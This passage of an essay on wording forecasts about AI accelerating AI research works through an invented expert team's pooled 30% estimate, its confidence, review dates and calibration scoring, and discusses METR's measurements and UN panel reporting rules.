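Mastrandrea and colleagues want findings to be general enough to reflect the evidence but not so general that they lose substance. "Dramatically" is too general, because no later measurement could distinguish a dramatic increase in pace from a merely large one.

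According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The company must also be able to plausibly attribute the rise to AI. The team adopts the factor of two but accepts any cause, because public data are not enough to determine what caused a rise.

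The statement also needs a measure. Task length is the best known, but METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, nobody could reliably detect a change of pace. The team therefore chooses a broad index that combines many benchmarks, like the one the UN Panel charted in July, and counts only publicly released models, which outsiders can test.

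> It is plausible that, by 2030, the best public AI models will improve at least twice as fast on a broad index of benchmarks.

The statement still lacks a baseline. In the UN Panel's chart, the index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterward. Twice the older rate is 16.2 points a year, which AI has almost reached already. Bengio and colleagues contrast acceleration with "current rates", so the team uses 15.3 as the baseline. The best models would gain about 61 points in four years at that rate and about 122 at twice that rate.

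> It is plausible that the best public AI models will gain at least 122 points on the index between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, twice their pace since April 2024.

A four-year total is easy to check, but it can miss a late jump. If the pace stayed at 15.3 points a year until the end of 2029, the models would have to gain about 77 points in 2030 alone for the statement to come true, five times the usual amount. A team that worries about a late jump should ask a separate question about the final year.

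The members have to settle all this before anyone gives a probability. Otherwise, members who seem to disagree about the future may only have different events in mind. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

### Eleven private estimates

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stick too closely to earlier versions. They suggest that each member write down an estimate before the discussion. For AI acceleration, the obvious earlier figure that estimates could stick to is the 20% from METR's 2025 pilot study, which concerned a different event. The invented team's members write down their numbers, discuss their reasons, and then revise the numbers in private.

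Real experts are divided on such questions. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability of this at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. The invented team's final estimates are spread more widely, at 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 45, 60 and 75%†.

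> Eleven experts gave probabilities from 5% to 75%† that the best public AI models will gain at least 122 points on the index between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. A 122-point gain over those four years would be twice their pace since April 2024.

The team agreed beforehand to pool its estimates by taking the mean, so that the probabilities for slower, steady and faster progress add up to 100%. The mean here is 30%† and the median is 25%†.

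> The best public AI models have about a 30%† chance (mean of eleven experts, who ranged from 5% to 75%†) of gaining at least 122 points by the end of 2030, twice their pace since April 2024.

### Why not "unlikely"?

The IPCC, American and British scales all call 30% "unlikely", so the dual format is easy to apply:

> It is unlikely (about 30%†) that the best public AI models will gain at least 122 points by the end of 2030, twice their pace since April 2024.

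But Kent thought "improbable" would sound too negative for a probability of 30%, and readers of "unlikely" tend to think of reasons why an event won't happen. The team needs a phrase that directs attention to the event happening, and can define one. Budescu recommends a table whose ranges do not overlap. In such a table, "a moderate chance" could mean 20–40%.

> There is a moderate chance (about 30%†) that the best public AI models will gain at least 122 points by the end of 2030, twice their pace since April 2024.

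"Moderate chance" is only a suggestion, and the team would have to test it on readers. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise considering both sides of a statement, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. The longer versions below do this by also giving the other outcomes.

### Confidence, omissions and a review date

The team has low confidence in its 30% estimate and should explain why. Its members disagree widely, nobody has scored enough forecasts of this kind to know who is good at them, and the most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from one company, which redacted most of it.

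> There is a moderate chance (about 30%†, low confidence) that the best public AI models will gain at least 122 points by the end of 2030, twice their pace since April 2024. Confidence is low because experts disagree widely and few comparable forecasts have a known outcome.

The statement then lists what the number does not cover and whether each gap is likely to make it too high or too low. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so they may overstate progress in open-ended work. Leaving out unreleased models may hide progress. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

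> The index does not cover open-ended work, where progress may be slower, or unreleased models, where it may be faster.

Finally, the statement needs dates. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 50% success by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March 5, after the release of Opus 4.6, she had written that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Her view changed within seven weeks, so a body that reviews its forecasts once a year will often be publishing numbers its members no longer believe.

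> This estimate uses evidence available by December 5, 2026. The team will review it by June 5, 2027, or sooner if the best public model gains 15 points before then.

A gain of 15 points within those six months would be twice the baseline pace, so the team chose it as the trigger for an early review.

### The three finished versions

Most people will only see the headline sentence, so it has to make sense on its own. It leaves out the points, which mean nothing to a general reader, but keeps the measure, the baseline and the dates.

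> There is a moderate chance (about 30%†, low confidence) that the best public AI models will improve at least twice as fast on benchmarks in 2027–2030 as they have since April 2024.

The summary paragraph is for an official who has a minute to read it.

> There is a moderate chance (about 30%†) that the best public AI models will improve at least twice as fast on a broad index of benchmarks in 2027–2030 as they have since April 2024. There is a 15%† chance that they will improve less than half as fast, and a 55%† chance of something in between. Confidence is low, because the eleven experts' estimates run from 5% to 75%† and few comparable forecasts have a known outcome. The index does not cover open-ended work, where progress may be slower, or unreleased models, where it may be faster. The estimate uses evidence available by December 5, 2026, and the team will review it by June 5, 2027.

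The technical entry is for readers who want to check or score the judgment. It should also give the probability of more extreme outcomes, which Mastrandrea and colleagues consider especially important for decisions about risk. METR's introduction to its pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, a much greater acceleration than a doubling.

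| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The best score of any public AI model rises by at least 122 points between December 31, 2026 and December 31, 2030 |
| Baseline | 15.3 points a year since April 2024, from the UN Panel's chart |
| Cause | Any |
| Who decides | Two outside statisticians, named now, who also choose a substitute if the index ends |
| Estimates | 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 45, 60 and 75%†; mean 30%†, median 25%† |
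| Extreme case | At least four times the baseline pace: 6%†, included in the 30%† |
| Premise that divides the team | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028: 20%†. The event has a probability of 70%† with it and 20%† without it |
| Evidence for a higher figure | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled |
| Evidence for a lower figure | The speed-up is about 1.4 times when METR includes all developers; Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October |
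| Deliberate slowdown | Members allowed for one in their estimates |
| Confidence | Low, for the reasons in the summary |
| Evidence cutoff and review | December 5, 2026; June 5, 2027 |

The row on the divisive premise shows where the 30% comes from: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. Each member should do this calculation with their own three numbers before the team averages the results. For "full automation", the team could borrow Cotra's definition, in which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. The definition is exact, but no company is going to test it this way, so somebody would have to judge from indirect evidence whether it had been met.

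### Saying that acceleration is already under way

A forecast gives the probability of an event, but for a change that has already happened, a body should report the size of the change, who measured it and when, and how far off the measurement could be. The past tense also helps, because "is accelerating" goes out of date unnoticed.

> By October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (medium confidence). METR, which made this estimate, would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. Its estimate for all developers together, based only on benchmark scores, is about 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI caused most of the speedup at Anthropic, but is very unsure of the share.

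Medium confidence seems defensible. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment from the company. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. However, Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous and relied on records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

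The cause gets its own sentence because the evidence for it is weaker. Some of that evidence is employees' opinions about how much AI helps them. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing, and added that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. An assessment body can cite a survey like that but should not become much more confident because of it.

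The body should also report METR's comparison as METR made it, and not use it to judge whether Anthropic has crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company already has. She may be right, but the threshold compares today's pace with the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR compared it with the average over 19 months. If those months were slow, twice their average pace is less than twice the fastest rate.

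### Four common failures

| Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Could" with no probability | AI could surpass every human expert before 2029. | Erdil gives this a probability of around 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. |
| A likelihood term for an undefined event | AI progress is likely to speed up. | The best public models are likely (about 70%†) to gain more than 15.3 points on the index in 2027. |
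| A range that omits the unmodeled part | Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5–2.8). | They have risen 1.9 times as fast. Errors in the scores alone give a range of 1.5–2.8, and other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. |
| "No evidence of" read as "evidence of no" | There is no evidence that AI can do AI research by itself. | In October 2026, AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training at Anthropic, METR reports. Researchers there saw early signs that it might soon. |

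METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 has a milder form of the problem with the IPCC's 59 cm, since it gives precise bounds for the part of the uncertainty that was easiest to calculate. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, which is the better choice if there is room for only one range.

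How much "no evidence" should reassure anyone depends on how hard people looked. Let *p* be the probability of a phenomenon before the search and *d* the chance that the search would detect it if it were there. If the search finds nothing and never gives false alarms, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 30%. A search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 4% if it had a 90% chance of detecting the phenomenon when present, but only to about 28% if it had a 10% chance. Outsiders with access only to public models are much closer to the second case, so a body that writes "no evidence" should also say what the searchers could see.

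### Trying a draft on readers

A body can test its wording in a few days by giving different versions of the sentence to random groups of readers, as Budescu and his colleagues did with the IPCC's terms. It could ask readers what probability the authors meant, what probability they themselves would give, what would have to happen for the forecast to come true, and what they would do about it if they were in government. The third question may be the most revealing. If many readers answer "robots take over", the event needs a clearer description.

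Suppose 40% of readers understand one version correctly and the body hopes another version will raise this to 55%. The body needs about 170 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test with 20 people per version could reveal a badly confusing phrase, but it could not show which of two decent phrases is clearer.

Some of the readers should be officials, and some should read the translations. One group should see the headline without the paragraph under it, because most people will see only the headline. The body should also decide in advance what counts as passing, for example that at least 70% of readers give an estimate between 20% and 40%. Otherwise its members will be tempted to excuse a poor result for wording they liked.

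### Nine out of ten and 27 out of 30

Suppose that a body publishes ten statements with a probability of 70% each, and nine come true. This looks too cautious, but a perfectly calibrated body would often do as well by luck. For *n* independent statements with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* come true is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* statements out of *n*. For nine or more out of ten at 70%, this is about 15%. Nobody should accuse a body of excess caution on that evidence. If the body keeps going and 27 of 30 statements come true, the share is still 90%, but the chance of a calibrated body doing at least that well is only about 1%.

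If the body had written "likely" every time and given no numbers, no one could have detected its caution from the results. Both records would fit the IPCC's 66–100% range for "likely", and so would 270 successes in 300 statements.

The same problem affects the Brier score, the squared gap between probability and outcome, averaged here over all the statements. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. With nine successes in ten, a body that said 70% scores 0.13 and one that said 90% scores 0.09, so caution worsens the score by 0.04. To score a body that wrote only "likely", somebody must first pick a number for the word. The middle of the range, 83%, gives about 0.095, so the body would look nearly as good as the one that said 90%, even if its members had meant 70%.

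The formula for *k* successes assumes independent statements, but forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together. If 30 statements have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as four or five independent ones, and 27 successes are much weaker evidence. A body should therefore spread its forecasts across subjects and include some that settle soon. The invented team could add a question about the index's gain in 2027, which it could score in early 2028 instead of waiting until 2031.

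The meaning of a score also depends on which outcome the statement predicts. If a body gives a 70% chance that progress will *not* accelerate, and such statements come true 90% of the time, it has been too alarming. For each statement, the body should record which outcome is more worrying before anyone knows the result. It should also keep every old version. If the team raises its 30% to 50% in June, the record should show both numbers. Otherwise, a last-minute correction could hide four years of error.

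### Is "30%" falsely precise?

Budescu observes that people tend to avoid exact numbers because such numbers can imply more precision than anyone has. Kent's "poets" made the same complaint, which is fair against a figure like "31.4%". The eleven estimates in the example have a standard deviation of about 23 points, so the standard error of their mean is about 7 points. Another eleven experts drawn from the same population could easily have produced a mean of 25% or 37%. An official whose precaution breaks even at 28% should not treat "30%" as enough to decide whether to take it.

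The roughness of experts' beliefs is a good reason to round their numbers and print the spread and confidence level beside them, but a poor reason to replace the numbers with "unlikely". The beliefs would be just as rough, and readers would have a less precise idea of them. Most people already understand from "about 30%" that 27% would not be a surprise. If a body publishes the experts' numbers, it can also score them to find out whether they contain real information.

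Experts have no usable probability for some questions, and an assessment body should not give one in those cases. A reasonable sign is that members cannot say whether their own estimate is closer to 5% or to 60%, even after agreeing on what the event is.

### Numbers without their context

People will quote a number without its context. When METR published its findings on Anthropic, AP (2026) summarized them in one sentence, saying that the company was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary is fair for its length, but it omits the range, the restriction to well-specified tasks and the actual baseline.

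Words lose their context just as easily, though. Journalists could have shortened "significantly faster on well-specified tasks" to "significantly faster", and readers would have had even less to go on. A body can make this less likely by putting the essential context in the headline sentence. In "at least twice as fast on benchmarks", the qualifier is harder to cut than it would be if the benchmarks were explained two paragraphs later. The body can also publish a short version for journalists to copy.

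The objection is stronger for very small and very large numbers, which are memorable and which readers handle badly. A 6% chance of a fourfold acceleration might become the only figure anyone remembers, so the invented team gives it only in the technical entry. Officials who read only the summary won't see it, though they might want to prepare for that case. Other teams could reasonably choose differently.

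### Governments and proposals for AI panels

Some governments may not want a body to publish a probability that they would then have to act on or explain ignoring. They can't veto the findings of either AI body, but they fund the work and read the results, and they may be unreceptive if a new format surprises them. A body would do better to announce the format a year ahead, before anyone knows whether the number will be 5% or 60%. If members refuse to sign a pooled figure, the body can publish their individual estimates without names, which commits nobody to the average.

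An Oxford proposal, written while the UN was still negotiating the Panel's design, would have given governments more control. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended that an expert committee write an annual report and a council of 40 states approve it. They also wanted working groups to publish extra reports on urgent topics and to report twice a year, which would fit a six-month review date well.

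Morse and colleagues rely on a norm that reports include all credible positions on an issue, rather than on a table of likelihood terms. They expect the norm to provide valuable information about the underlying uncertainty. It would have prevented the weak statements that come from printing only what everybody accepts. But an official who reads that some experts expect acceleration and others do not learns little more than from the word "plausible". The norm would work much better if each position came with a probability and the number of experts who hold it. The proposal also does not explain how to decide which positions are credible, or who should decide.

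Under their voting rules, any state on the council could have added a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would have taken two-thirds of the council (27 of 40 states). A "30%" could therefore have stayed in the text even if 26 states disliked it. But approving the whole report would also have taken two-thirds, so those 26 states could have blocked it, and the experts would probably have had to bargain over the number anyway.
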